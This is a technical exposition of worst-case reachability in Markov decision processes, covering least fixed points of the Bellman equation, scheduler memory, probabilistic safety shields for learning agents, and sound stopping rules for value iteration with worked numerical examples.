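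The rule lets us check a bound for infinitely many schedulers with a few lines of arithmetic. To show that the machine fails with probability at most 0.7, we set x(running) = 0.7, x(failed) = 1 and x(stopped) = 0. In "running", the two averages are 0.5 for "rush" and 0.2 + 0.7 · 0.7 = 0.69 for "continue". Neither exceeds 0.7, and the two absorbing states keep their values, so the bound holds against every scheduler, with or without memory. The check also succeeds with x(running) = 2/3, which proves the exact upper bound. It fails with 0.6 because "continue" then gives 0.62, which exceeds 0.6.

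A correct bound can still fail the check. Suppose x(running) is 2/3 but we enter 0.5 for "stopped". Both numbers are correct upper bounds, but the average for "continue" is now about 0.717, which exceeds 2/3, so the check fails. The rule also requires x to be non-negative. If negative entries were allowed, x(stopped) = −1 and x(running) = 1/3 would solve the Bellman equation, even though 1/3 is well below the true value.

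Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, obtain the same rule from the Knaster–Tarski theorem, which states that every monotone function F on a complete lattice has a least fixed point, namely the infimum of all x with F(x) ≤ x. A complete lattice is an ordered set in which every subset has a supremum and an infimum, and the vectors with entries in [0, 1] form one. This argument needs no iteration, and the paper bases its certificates for upper bounds on it. But it doesn't show that applying F repeatedly, starting from the least element, converges to the least fixed point. The limit theorem proves this convergence for Φ.

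The least-fixed-point description also holds well beyond finite models. Grover, Křetínský and colleagues (2020) use it in *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes* for systems whose states and actions are continuous quantities, such as a robot's position or its throttle setting. Sums over next states become integrals, so V has to be a function that can be integrated. When there are countably many actions, Ross derives this from the limit theorem, because each V_n is measurable and a limit of measurable functions is measurable.

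### Why "least" matters

The Bellman equation of the original machine already has more than one solution. For "stopped" it requires only x(stopped) = x(stopped), which holds for any number. If x(stopped) = c, then x(running) must be 2/3 + c/3. Setting c = 0 gives V, and setting c = 1 gives the vector that is 1 everywhere, which solves the Bellman equation of every model, as Chatterjee and colleagues point out.

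In the example, setting x(s) = 0 for every state from which no scheduler can reach B gives x(stopped) = 0 and leaves x(running) = 2/3 as the only solution. This constraint does not guarantee a unique solution for every finite MDP, although Katoen's lecture slides present it as doing so. Adding one action to the machine is enough to allow more than one solution.

Let "running" have a third action, "idle", which leads back to "running" with probability 1. Idling doesn't change the worst case. In the recurrence

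V_n(running) = max(0.5, 0.2 + 0.7 · V_{n−1}(running), V_{n−1}(running)),

the last term comes from "idle". It is never the largest, because 0.2 + 0.7v exceeds v whenever v is below 2/3. So every V_n keeps its old value and V(running) is still 2/3. The Bellman equation, however, is now

x = max(0.5, 0.2 + 0.7x, x), where x stands for x(running) and x(stopped) = 0.

This holds exactly when neither of the first two terms exceeds x, which is true for every x from 2/3 to 1. Setting "stopped" to 0 doesn't help, nor does knowing which states can reach B, since "running" can.

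The value x = 0.9 satisfies the equation because idling leads to a state with value 0.9, which has that value because the scheduler could idle again, and so on. No action ever brings the machine to "failed" with enough probability to justify 0.9, and a scheduler that idles forever reaches "failed" with probability 0. The iteration from below avoids this circularity because V_0 is positive only at states already in B, and every later increase comes from an actual path into B.

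"Running" and "idle" together form an end component, which is a set of states, with some of their actions, where a scheduler can stay forever and keep visiting every state. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (Ashok, Brázdil and colleagues, 2018) notes that end components can also keep an iteration that starts from above at too high a value. If "idle" is available and x(running) starts at 1, every round returns 1.

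The induction rule has no counterpart for lower bounds because of the extra solutions. Every x(running) from 2/3 to 1 satisfies x ≤ Φ(x), but only 2/3 is a true lower bound on V(running).

### Positive dynamic programming

These facts are part of the older theory of positive dynamic programming, in which a decision maker collects non-negative rewards and tries to maximise their expected total, without discounting. Worst-case reachability is the special case where the reward is 1 when the system first enters B and 0 at all other times, so the expected total is the probability of ever reaching B.

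David Blackwell worked out the theory in 1967. *Positive Dynamic Programming* (Peerzada, 2024), a commentary on Blackwell's article of the same name, restates the main results, including the general form of the induction rule. If a non-negative function u is, in every state and for every action, at least the expected immediate reward plus the expected value of u in the next state, then no plan has an expected income above u. With countably many actions, the best achievable income is the smallest non-negative fixed point of the corresponding operator, and applying the operator repeatedly to 0 gives a sequence that converges to it. For the reachability reward, n applications give V_n(s) in every state outside B.

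Peerzada contrasts this with Blackwell's earlier work on discounted rewards, where the fixed point is unique among bounded functions. A discount factor β < 1 multiplies whatever comes after the current step. If two solutions differed by at most d in every state, applying the operator to both would show that they differ by at most βd, so d must be 0. Discounting would also remove the extra solutions in the machine with "idle", because idling would turn x into βx, but it would change the answer. With β = 0.99, the unique solution is x(running) = 0.198/0.307, or about 0.645, which understates the true risk of 2/3.

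The induction rule also gives a test for whether a given scheduler is the worst possible. Let x(s) be the probability of reaching B from s under that scheduler. If x solves the Bellman equation, then V ≤ x by the rule, and x ≤ V because V is the supremum over all schedulers, so x = V. Conversely, a scheduler that attains V passes the test because V is a fixed point. Ross credits this criterion to Blackwell. "Always rush" fails the test because its value in "running" is 0.5, while choosing "continue" once and then rushing would give 0.2 + 0.7 · 0.5 = 0.55. "Always continue" passes, even in the machine with "idle".

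Ross applies the criterion to a gambler who wants to reach a fortune of N before going broke. With a fortune of i, the gambler may bet any whole number up to i, and wins each bet with probability p. Let N = 4 and p = 2/3. A timid gambler, who always bets 1, reaches the goal from fortunes of 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 8/15, 12/15 and 14/15. The only other bet worth considering is 2 at a fortune of 2, which succeeds with probability 10/15, less than the timid gambler's 12/15. The timid probabilities therefore solve the Bellman equation, and no strategy, however elaborate, does better.

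If p is 1/3 instead, the timid gambler succeeds from 2 with probability only 1/5, while betting everything succeeds with probability 1/3, so timid play fails the test. Ross proves in general that timid play is optimal for p ≥ 1/2. Dubins and Savage had already shown that bold play is optimal for p ≤ 1/2. In bold play, the gambler bets the whole fortune, or just the amount still missing if that is smaller.

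### The minimum in a finite model

A designer who controls the open choices wants the lowest probability of failure. Let m_n(s) be the infimum over all schedulers of the probability of reaching B within n steps, and m(s) the infimum for ever reaching B. The sequence m_n(s) rises with n and never exceeds m(s), just as for the maximum. The rest of the proof doesn't carry over. We would have to swap an infimum over schedulers with a supremum over deadlines, and in general this is only possible at the cost of an inequality:

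lim m_n(s) = sup over n of inf over σ ≤ inf over σ of sup over n = m(s).

In the table of schedulers and deadlines, the smallest entry in each column may lie in a different row, and each of those rows may contain much larger entries in later columns.

In a finite MDP the two sides are nevertheless equal. Write ℓ(s) for the limit of m_n(s). The values m_n follow the recurrence for V_n with a minimum in place of the maximum. A state s outside B has finitely many actions, so at least one of them attains the minimum in infinitely many rounds. Call it b(s). In those rounds

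m_n(s) = Σ_t δ(s, b(s), t) · m_{n−1}(t),

and taking the limit along them gives ℓ(s) = Σ_t δ(s, b(s), t) · ℓ(t). Now consider the scheduler that always plays b(s), and delete all other actions from the model. Then ℓ solves the Bellman equation of what is left, so by the induction rule this scheduler reaches B from s with probability at most ℓ(s). Hence m(s) ≤ ℓ(s), and the two are equal.

For the original machine, without "idle", the values of m_n(running) are 0.2, 0.34, 0.438 and 0.5, and they stay at 0.5 from then on. Continuing is safer for short deadlines, but "rush" attains the minimum for deadlines of four or more rounds. The lowest possible probability of ever failing is therefore 0.5, and a designer who always rushes achieves it.

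Here too the relevant solution is the least one, and a scheduler whose values solve the equation need not be optimal. Ross shows this with a two-state example. In the first state, the decision maker can stay at no cost or pay 1 to move to the second, where everything is free. Always paying costs 1 in total, and x = 1 solves the equation x = min(x, 1), but staying forever costs 0. For minima in finite MDPs, however, the simple repair of setting the value to 0 in every state whose minimum is 0 leaves only one solution, a result that Chatterjee and colleagues cite.

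### When infinite choice breaks the limit

Suppose a state "start" has infinitely many actions, numbered 1, 2, 3, …, and action k leads through a chain of intermediate states to B in exactly k steps. For any deadline n, a scheduler can avoid B until after the deadline by choosing action n + 1. So m_n(start) = 0 for every n, and the limit is 0. But every action eventually leads to B, so failure is certain even if the scheduler chooses at random, and m(start) = 1.

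The finite proof fails because action k attains the minimum only in rounds n < k, so no action attains it infinitely often. The theorem for the maximum relies on an asymmetry that Ross makes explicit. If a scheduler that is nearly optimal for n steps keeps running, later steps can raise the probability of reaching B but cannot lower it. This helps when maximising that probability and hurts when minimising it.

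Having infinitely many actions is not enough to make the limit wrong. *Taming denumerable Markov decision processes with decisiveness* (Bertrand, Bouyer and colleagues, 2020) gives a model in which action i leads to the target with probability 2^(−i) and otherwise to a safe end state. No scheduler attains the infimum of 0, but the limit is correct. The limit is correct whenever there are finitely many states. The values m_n then converge uniformly, so ℓ still solves the equation, and a scheduler whose i-th choice comes within ε/2^i of the infimum reaches B with probability at most ℓ(s) + ε. The proof for finite MDPs also still works with infinitely many states if each has finitely many actions, so the countdown needs both infinitely many states and a state with infinitely many actions.

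Strauch introduced negative dynamic programming, which minimises a total of non-negative costs. The name comes from treating costs as negative rewards. Maitra and Sudderth (1990), in *The Optimal Reward Operator in Negative Dynamic Programming*, use a similar countdown in an example and prove that iteration still finds the right answer if it continues past the limit of the finite steps. In the model above, the limit of the step-bounded minima is 1 in every intermediate state and 0 in "start". Applying the operator once more gives "start" the value 1 too, since every action there leads to a state with value 1. So the limit was not a fixed point, and the least fixed point is still the correct minimum.

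One additional round doesn't always suffice. We can add a state before "start" with infinitely many actions, each of which sets how many steps the system waits before reaching "start". After the first limit and one more round, "start" has the value 1, and the waiting states then change to 1 one by one. The new state keeps the value 0 until all of them have changed, so it needs a second infinite sequence of rounds and then one more round. Longer constructions of this kind need ever longer iterations. Maitra and Sudderth note that even for models with countably many states and actions, no single bound on the number of repetitions works for all of them.

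## How much memory does a worst-case scheduler need?

The definitions of V and V_n allow schedulers to remember the entire history, but the worst ones need far less. In a finite MDP, a scheduler with no memory can attain the unbounded value. With a deadline, the worst scheduler may have to count steps. A related task, keeping a running system below a risk threshold while someone else proposes the actions, requires more memory.

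### No memory without a deadline

In every finite MDP, some deterministic memoryless scheduler achieves the unbounded value, reaching B with probability V(s) from every state s.

A finite model has finitely many ways to assign one action to each state, so the supremum over infinitely many schedulers is a maximum over a finite list. For the original machine, the list has two entries, "always rush" and "always continue".

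Since V solves the Bellman equation, every state s outside B has at least one maximising action, an action a with Σ_t δ(s, a, t) · V(t) = V(s). Choosing an arbitrary maximising action in each state does not always give an optimal scheduler, although a slide in Katoen's 2018 lecture presents this rule as a way to obtain one from the values. In the machine with the extra action "idle", both "continue" and "idle" are maximising in "running", with an average of 2/3, but a scheduler that always idles never reaches B. Idling ten times does no harm, because the scheduler can still continue afterwards and fail with probability 2/3. Only idling forever lowers the probability. Christel Baier's 2017 tutorial *Probabilistic Model Checking* states that under every scheduler, almost every infinite run eventually settles in an end component. Choosing maximising actions can fail to give an optimal scheduler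 only if those actions can keep the run in an end component outside B whose states have positive value.

A progress condition fixes this, and Katoen's proof of the theorem includes it. Let d(s) be the length of the shortest path from s to B that uses only maximising actions. In every state outside B with V(s) > 0, the scheduler must choose a maximising action that leads with positive probability to a state t with d(t) = d(s) − 1. In states with V(s) = 0, it can choose any action. For the machine, d(running) = 1. "Continue" qualifies because it can lead straight to "failed", and "idle" doesn't because it only leads back to "running".

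### Why the progress condition is enough

We first need to show that d(s) is finite whenever V(s) > 0. Katoen deletes all non-maximising actions and asserts that the highest probability of reaching B stays the same. The following argument supplies the missing proof.

Suppose some states with positive value have no path to B through maximising actions. Let v be the highest value among them, and T the set of those with value v. A maximising action in a state of T leads only to states that also have no such path, so none of these successors has a value above v. Their average value is v, so they all have value v and lie in T. The system can therefore leave T only through a non-maximising action. There are finitely many of these, each with an average below v, so all their averages are at most v − ε for some ε > 0. A scheduler that starts in T must take one of them before it can reach B, and from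 then on it reaches B with probability at most v − ε. So no scheduler reaches B from T with probability above v − ε, which contradicts the fact that states in T have value v.

Now let f be the scheduler that the progress condition gives. It is deterministic and memoryless, and each of its choices outside B preserves the average value:

V(s) = Σ_t δ(s, f(s), t) · V(t).

Make the bad states absorbing and apply this equation n times. Then V(s) is the average of V over the possible states after n steps. Bad states contribute the probability that f has reached B by then. States with value 0 contribute nothing. The remaining states contribute at most r_n, the probability that the system is still outside B in a state with positive value. So

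V(s) ≤ P_f(s, reach B within n steps) + r_n.

It remains to show that r_n tends to 0. Let p be the smallest positive transition probability and N the number of states. From any state outside B with positive value, f moves one step closer to B with probability at least p, so it reaches B within N steps with probability at least p^N. Hence r_n is at most (1 − p^N)^k after n = kN steps, which tends to 0 as k grows. In the limit, V(s) ≤ P_f(s, ever reach B). The opposite inequality holds by the definition of V, so f attains V from every state.

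For "always continue", r_n = 0.7^n. For "always idle", r_n = 1 for every n, and the argument breaks down.

Minimising the probability of failure requires no progress condition, because postponing failure forever is what a designer wants. By the induction rule, any memoryless scheduler that always plays a minimising action attains m(s), the lowest probability of ever reaching B.

### Where the theorem stops

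The theorem concerns reaching a single set of states. Katoen gives an example where the goal is to visit both a state a and a state b, and each of two actions helps reach only one of them. A deterministic memoryless scheduler always repeats the same action, so it succeeds with probability 0. Alternating between the actions succeeds with probability 1 and requires only one bit of memory. Choosing between them by a coin toss at each visit also works.

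Finiteness also matters because a state with infinitely many actions may have no maximising action. In the three-state model by Bertrand and colleagues, for example, every action is worse than the next one. No scheduler attains the supremum in that model, even with memory, but deterministic memoryless schedulers can come arbitrarily close. According to *Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2017), they can do so for reachability even with infinitely many choices per state, whereas the other objectives in its comparison can require infinite memory.

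### A deadline calls for a step counter

With two steps left, the worst scheduler for the machine continues and then rushes, so the machine fails with probability 0.2 + 0.7 · 0.5 = 0.55.

A memoryless scheduler cannot do this, because both decisions fall in the same state. If it doesn't randomise, the best it can do is 0.5, by always rushing. Suppose instead that it rushes with probability r every time. In each step from "running", the machine then fails with probability 0.5r + 0.2(1 − r) = 0.2 + 0.3r and keeps running with probability 0.7(1 − r). Within two steps it fails with probability

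(0.2 + 0.3r) · (1 + 0.7(1 − r)) = 0.34 + 0.37r − 0.21r².

This is largest at r = 0.37/0.42, or about 0.88, where it equals about 0.503. So the best memoryless scheduler falls short of 0.55.

Randomising helps here because it sometimes produces "continue" first and "rush" second, though it never helps a scheduler that can count steps. It works less well than counting, because producing that order every time would require r to be 0 at the first step and 1 at the second.

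For a deadline of n steps, a scheduler needs only a counter with n values, since the proof for backward induction showed that no other information about the past raises the probability. Ten bits are enough for a thousand steps. *How to Play in Infinite MDPs* describes a step counter as a very restricted form of infinite memory, because the counter there has no upper limit.

The advantage of counting steps tends to zero as the deadline n grows, because in every finite MDP both V_n(s) and the probability that the optimal memoryless scheduler f reaches B from s within n steps converge to V(s).

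For short deadlines, however, checking only memoryless schedulers can make an unsafe system appear safe. An example is the system with states s and t in Jansen's slides, taken from a paper by Baier and Kwiatkowska. The highest probability of reaching the target from s within three steps is 5/16, but each of the two deterministic memoryless schedulers reaches it with probability only 1/4. Tossing a fair coin at every visit to s raises this to 17/64, which is still less than 5/16 (20/64). A tool restricted to the two deterministic schedulers would wrongly report that the worst case is at most 1/4.

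The mistake also occurs in print. In *Efficient Computation of Time-Bounded Reachability Probabilities in Uniform Continuous-Time Markov Decision Processes*, Baier, Haverkort and colleagues (2004) remark in passing that memoryless schedulers suffice when the number of steps is bounded, citing the Baier–Kwiatkowska paper. Their paper is about models in which the system spends a random amount of time in each state, and they show that memory does matter for these models. In one example with a time limit of 0.5, the two memoryless schedulers succeed with probabilities 0.3935 and 0.3996, while a scheduler that switches actions after one step succeeds with probability 0.4152.

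In continuous time, counting steps may not be enough for a scheduler to be optimal. Another of their examples has two actions, which reach the target within the remaining time t with probabilities 1 − e^(−t) and 1 − e^(−2t)(1 + 2t). The first probability is higher when t is below about 1.26, and the second is higher above that. The best scheduler needs a clock, because the number of steps taken doesn't determine how much time is left.

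### Keeping a running system below a threshold

So far the scheduler has chosen actions to cause failure. Now suppose an agent, such as a program trained by reinforcement learning, chooses them for its own purposes, and an operator wants the probability of ever reaching B to be at most a safety threshold λ. If V is at most λ in the starting state, every scheduler is acceptable, so the operator doesn't need to do anything. Otherwise, the operator can use a shield, a filter between the agent and the system. The shield receives the history and the agent's proposed choice, and either passes the choice on or replaces it with a safer one.

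Suppose the threshold λ is 0.58 for the original machine. Continuing once and then rushing fails with probability 0.55, which is acceptable, but continuing twice and then rushing fails with probability 0.585, which exceeds the threshold. A shield that gives the agent as much freedom as the threshold permits must therefore allow "continue" the first time and block it the second time, although the machine is in "running" both times.

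A step counter is enough for that, but not in general. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, give an example with three stages. At each of the first two, the agent can take a risky action, which fails with probability 0.1 and otherwise leads to the next stage, or a cautious one, which carries no immediate risk. The third stage fails with probability 0.1 regardless. The total failure probability is

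- 0.1 if the agent is cautious twice,
- 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.19 if it takes one risk,
- 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271 if it takes both.

With λ = 0.2, the risky action at the second stage is acceptable only if the agent was cautious at the first. The state and the number of steps are the same in both cases, so the shield has to remember the earlier action. (The paper's introduction describes this example with a threshold of 0.1, but at that level even a single risk is too much. The numbers fit the 0.2 of its later calculation.)

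An older type of shield checks each action separately and blocks any that raises the lowest achievable risk by more than a set factor. In this example, each risky action raises that risk from 0.1 to 0.19. A limit loose enough to allow one therefore allows both, and the total risk exceeds the threshold.

### What no shield can do

Ideally, a shield would keep every agent's failure probability at or below λ and never interfere with a scheduler that already meets this bound. For λ = 0, a memoryless shield can do this by allowing an action if and only if all its possible successors are states from which some scheduler can avoid B with certainty. A scheduler with failure probability 0 proposes only such actions, so the shield never interferes with it.

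Heck and colleagues prove that for every λ strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP for which no shield achieves both. For example, when λ = 0.5, the system moves from the start to "left" or "right" with probability 1/2 each. In either state, the agent chooses between a safe action, which ends the run without failure, and a fatal one, which leads to B.

| Choice in "left" | Choice in "right" | Failure probability | Acceptable? |
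|---|---|---|---|
| fatal | safe | 0.5 | yes |
| safe | fatal | 0.5 | yes |
| fatal | fatal | 1 | no |

Suppose the system is in "left" and the agent proposes the fatal action. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with the acceptable scheduler in the first row, so it must allow the action. The same reasoning applies in "right". But a shield that allows the fatal action in both states also allows the scheduler in the last row, which fails with certainty.

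More memory would not help, because the shield already has the complete history. That history does not show what the agent would have done in the other state, which the run did not visit. The same example works for other thresholds λ if some runs fail or end safely at the first step. With x = min(λ/2, (1 − λ)/2), the start can lead to B with probability λ − x, to "left" and "right" with probability x each, and otherwise to a safe end. The total probability of reaching B is then exactly λ with one fatal choice and greater than λ with two.

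The result rules out a perfect shield for all models, though some models have one. Heck and colleagues define an "optimistic" shield that assumes the safest behaviour on all other runs. At each step it adds to a running total

(probability of the history so far) · (Σ_t δ(s, a, t) · m(t) − m(s)),

the extra risk from choosing a instead of the safest action. It blocks a choice that would push the total above λ − m(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. For the machine with λ = 0.58, that budget is 0.58 − 0.5 = 0.08. The first "continue" uses 0.55 − 0.5 = 0.05. The second would add 0.7 · 0.05 = 0.035, for a total of 0.085, so the shield blocks it, as it should. The total is exact here because a machine that is still running can have only one past, so no choices are hidden on other runs. In the left–right example, each fatal action uses 0.5 of a budget of 0.5, so the optimistic shield passes both.

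Its "pessimistic" counterpart assumes the most dangerous behaviour on all other runs. It does guarantee the threshold, but it blocks both fatal actions in that example and was overly conservative in the experiments.

### Building a shield from experience

A workable compromise is to decide in advance which risks to allow. In the left–right example, a shield can allow the fatal action in "left" and forbid it in "right", or the other way round. Both shields are safe, and neither can allow anything more without violating the safety threshold. Heck and colleagues call such shields saturated and prove that one always exists.

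To approach one in practice, they start with a shield that permits only the safest actions and go through a log of histories and choices. They add an entry to the shield if the worst scheduler that the enlarged shield would allow still fails with probability at most λ. Each check is a worst-case reachability calculation, done by backward induction over the recorded histories. The order of the log matters because adding an early entry can raise the worst-case failure probability enough that a more useful later entry has to be rejected.

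The shield can also learn while the agent is in use, but only between episodes. Even if every run started with the same cautious shield, a shield that updated during runs could approve the fatal action in "left" on one run and in "right" on another, and the agent would again fail with certainty.

The experiments cover a slippery corridor with a pit, two drone-delivery grids and a power-management problem, each with three agents and three thresholds. The table shows one threshold per model for the "greedy" agent, which maximises reward and ignores safety. Each cell gives the failure probability, followed by the share of choices the shield allowed in episodes of 50 steps.

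| Model | λ | No shield | Zero-risk shield | Limit on each action | History-based, from a log | Memoryless, from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0; 2.0% | 0; 2.0% | 0.100; 20.2% | 0; 2.0% |
| Power management | 0.05 | 0.479 | 0; 77.1% | 0.479; about 100% | 0.050; 84.8% | 0.044; 84.4% |
| Drone, smaller model | 0.2 | 0.240 | 0; 20.7% | 0.240; about 100% | 0.200; 65.6% | 0.054; 23.9% |
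| Drone, larger model | 0.2 | 0.912 | 0; 16.0% | 0.139; 91.5% | 0.200; 74.3% | 0; 16.0% |

In two of these rows, the limit on each action left the agent's behavior unchanged and violated the threshold. In the larger drone model, it worked better than any of the guaranteed shields, but its construction does not ensure this. The history-based shield used almost exactly the permitted risk in all four cases. The memoryless shield was hardly more permissive than the zero-risk one in three of them.

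Using memory requires more data, though, because a history-based shield learns about each history separately. A memoryless shield that allows an action in a state allows it for every history that ends there. For a power-management agent that acted at random, with λ = 0.2, the memoryless shield allowed practically every choice and the history-based shield allowed 84.1%, even though both had the same log of a million steps.

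## When can the iteration be stopped?

The values V_n(s) rise towards the unbounded value V(s), but in most models they never reach it. A program therefore has to stop at some round n and report V_n(s) as an approximation, which may be far too low.

For years, the standard tools stopped when no value changed by more than a small tolerance from one round to the next. The default tolerance is usually 10^−6. Hartmanns and Kaminski point out in *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) that this tolerance has no formal relation to the error of the result.

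### Small changes, large errors

Suppose a state s has a single action, which leads to a bad state with probability δ/2, to a safe end with probability δ/2, and back to s with probability 1 − δ. The system eventually leaves s, and both exits are equally likely, so V(s) = 0.5. The step-bounded values are

V_n(s) = 0.5 · (1 − (1 − δ)^n).

With δ = 10^−6, the first round raises the value from 0 to 0.0000005. This change is below 10^−6, so the iteration stops and the program reports a millionth of the true risk. Getting within 0.01 of the true risk would take about 3.9 million rounds. This example simplifies one by Hartmanns and colleagues, in which the system returns to an earlier state instead of to s.

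A smaller tolerance doesn't solve the problem, because the test fails again for a smaller δ. Many tools divide the change by the new value before comparing it with the tolerance. This relative test runs longer here, but with the same tolerance it stops after about 693,000 rounds, when the value is 0.25.

How the last change relates to the remaining error depends on the speed of convergence. If the distance to V shrinks by a factor q in each round, then

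V − V_n = q/(1 − q) · (V_n − V_{n−1}).

In the running example, q is 0.7 from the second round on, so the error is 7/3 times the last change. A test with tolerance 0.01 stops at n = 7 with the value 0.6471, which is 0.0196 below 2/3. For the slow state above, the error is almost a million times the last change. If the problem has a discount factor β, the distance shrinks by at least that factor every round, and β/(1 − β) times the largest last change is a valid error bound. Without discounting, the program has no such factor from which to compute a bound.

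Convergence can be slow even if no single probability is small. *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs* (Haddad and Monmege, 2015) gives an example with two branches, one leading to the target and the other to a dead end. From the start, the system enters each branch with probability 1/2. At each state along a branch, it advances with probability 1/2 and otherwise returns to the start. If both ends are ten steps away, the start's value stays at 0 for nine rounds and becomes 1/1024 in the tenth. No other value changes in that round, so a test with tolerance 0.001 stops there, although the true value is 1/2 by symmetry.

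This system has no choices for a scheduler to make. Hartmanns and colleagues add to every state an action that ends the run immediately and reaches the target with probability 1/2. To maximise the probability of reaching the target, a scheduler should use this action only in the last state of the losing branch, which gives a value of 2/3. For branches of length 20, two model checkers that use the naive test report 0.500. The iteration needs many steps to detect the advantage of the better plan, and it stops while the immediate exit still has the highest computed value, so the scheduler it returns is also wrong.

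In *Sound Value Iteration*, Quatmann and Katoen (2018) tried the default test on a small MDP whose true value is 0.75. With a tolerance of 10^−6, PRISM returned 0.7248, as did Storm, another widely used model checker.

### Bounds from both sides

In 2014, Haddad and Monmege (*Reachability in MDPs*) and Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (*Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms*) independently published a reliable stopping rule that relies on computing an upper bound alongside the lower one. The method is called interval iteration.

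The lower sequence is V_n. The upper sequence uses the same Bellman operator Φ, with U_n = Φ(U_{n−1}), but starts from different values. U_0 is 0 in every state from which no scheduler can reach B and 1 everywhere else. A graph search finds the states with value 0 before the iteration starts.

Since V ≤ U_0 and Φ is monotone, V = Φ(V) ≤ Φ(U_0) = U_1, and repeating this step gives V ≤ U_n for every n. So V_n(s) ≤ V(s) ≤ U_n(s) in every round, and the program can stop as soon as the gap between the two bounds is small enough. Their midpoint then differs from V(s) by at most half the gap.

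For the original machine, U_n(running) = max(0.5, 0.2 + 0.7 · U_{n−1}(running)), starting from 1.

| n | Lower bound V_n(running) | Upper bound U_n(running) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.585 | 0.781 | 0.196 |
| 6 | 0.6387 | 0.7059 | 0.0672 |
| 12 | 0.6634 | 0.6713 | 0.0079 |

The upper bound is 2/3 + (1/3) · 0.7^n and the lower bound is 2/3 − (5/21) · 0.7^n, so the gap is (4/7) · 0.7^n. It first falls below 0.01 at n = 12.

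V_n counts runs that are still undecided after n steps as safe, and U_n counts them as failures. A run is undecided if it has reached neither B nor a state from which B is unreachable. Each sequence takes the maximum over schedulers separately.

Interval iteration does not speed up convergence on slow models. For the state that leaves with probability 10^−6, the gap after n rounds is (1 − 10^−6)^n, which takes about 4.6 million rounds to fall to 0.01. Haddad and Monmege's tool needed 10,548 rounds on their two-branch system to obtain the bounds 0.4995 and 0.5005. On Quatmann and Katoen's small MDP, PRISM and Storm needed roughly 300,000 rounds.

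The program can also test the gap relative to the size of the value. This matters if failures are rare, because an absolute error of 10^−6 is too large for estimating a risk of 10^−8. *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) describes a relative test with a typical tolerance of 10^−3 or 10^−6. It checks only the initial state, so other states may still have wide gaps when the iteration stops.

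### End components

In the machine with the extra action "idle", the upper sequence stays at 1, while the lower one still converges to 2/3. Both bounds are correct, but the gap never falls below 1/3, so the program runs forever.

The cause is the end component that "running" and "idle" form. In full, an end component consists of a non-empty set C of states and, for each state s in C, a non-empty set of actions available in s, such that

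- every chosen action leads only to states in C,
- from every state in C, the chosen actions can lead to every other state in C.

A scheduler that picks at random among the chosen actions never leaves C and visits every state in C infinitely often with probability 1. In the example, "continue" usually leads back to "running", but it can't belong to the end component because it can also lead to "failed" or "stopped". The two absorbing states, each with its action "stay", are also end components. They cause no trouble because their values are fixed at 1 and 0 from the start.

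In other end components, upper values that start at 1 never fall, because the chosen actions lead only to states with the same value. States outside these components can also receive wrong values. In an example by Haddad and Monmege, the best way out of a two-state end component reaches the target with probability 1/2, but the upper sequence stays at 1 in both states. A third state enters this component with probability 1/2, so its upper value stops at 0.7 instead of 0.45.

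Brázdil and colleagues write that end components are the only obstacle to convergence. Many earlier algorithms assumed that the model had none.

### Finding and collapsing them

An end component is maximal if no larger one contains it. If two end components share a state, their union is also an end component, so the maximal ones don't overlap. A program can find them by deleting actions:

1. Divide the states into strongly connected components, which are the largest sets in which every state can reach every other.
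2. Delete every action that can lead out of its own component.
3. Delete every state that has no actions left, along with all actions that can lead to it.
4. Repeat until nothing changes.

The procedure leaves exactly the maximal end components. Each pass except the last deletes at least one action, so the procedure takes polynomial time. In the machine with "idle", no two states can reach each other, so each is its own strongly connected component. The first pass deletes "rush" and "continue", and the second changes nothing.

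The next step replaces each maximal end component outside B with a single state. This state keeps only the actions that can lead out of the component. If there are none, the component can never reach B and becomes part of the safe end. For the machine, collapsing the component removes "idle" and restores the original model.

*A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) proves that collapsing does not change the highest probability of reaching B. If the best scheduler in the collapsed model leaves the merged state by some action a, a scheduler in the original model can move around inside the component until it reaches the state where a is available, which happens with probability 1, and then take a. Collapsing therefore cannot raise the highest probability. It also cannot lower it, because collapsing only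 shortens paths and so cannot lower the highest probability of reaching B within n steps for any n, or the limit of these probabilities. The same reasoning shows that all states of an end component outside B have the same value V.

The collapse is simpler when the scheduler minimises the probability of failure. A scheduler that enters an end component outside B can stay there forever and never fail, so all of these components merge into the safe end, even if they have exits. In the machine with "idle", "running" would merge with "stopped", because a scheduler that always chooses "idle" there never fails.

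### Why the two sequences then meet

For any state s whose value isn't fixed, let a be an action that attains the maximum in U_n(s). The lower bound V_n(s) is at least the average of V_{n−1} under the same action, so

U_n(s) − V_n(s) ≤ Σ_t δ(s, a, t) · (U_{n−1}(t) − V_{n−1}(t)).

At the start, the gap is 1 in undecided states and 0 elsewhere. Applying the inequality n times shows that the gap after n rounds is at most the highest probability, over all schedulers, that the run stays undecided for n steps. In the collapsed model, the probability of staying undecided for n steps tends to 0 under every scheduler, because a run that stayed undecided forever would have to settle in an end component, and none is left outside B and the safe end.

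How fast it tends to 0 depends on two numbers. One is η, the smallest positive transition probability. The other, I, comes from sorting the states into levels. B and the safe end form level 0, and a state belongs to level k + 1 if it is not on a lower level and each of its actions can lead to level k or below. I is the highest level. From any state and under any scheduler, the system moves down a level with probability at least η at each step, so it reaches level 0 within I steps with probability at least η^I. After kI steps, the run is still undecided with probability at most (1 − η^I)^k. Therefore

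I · ⌈log ε / log(1 − η^I)⌉

rounds are enough to bring the gap down to ε. (The brackets mean rounding up. The formula needs η < 1, so it does not cover models without chance.) The same number of rounds also brings V_n within ε of V in the collapsed model.

| Model | I | η | Target gap ε | Bound on the rounds | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 44 | 12 |
| Slow state, δ = 10^−6 | 1 | 5 · 10^−7 | 0.01 | about 9.2 million | about 4.6 million |
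| Two branches of ten steps | 10 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 70,710 | 10,548 |

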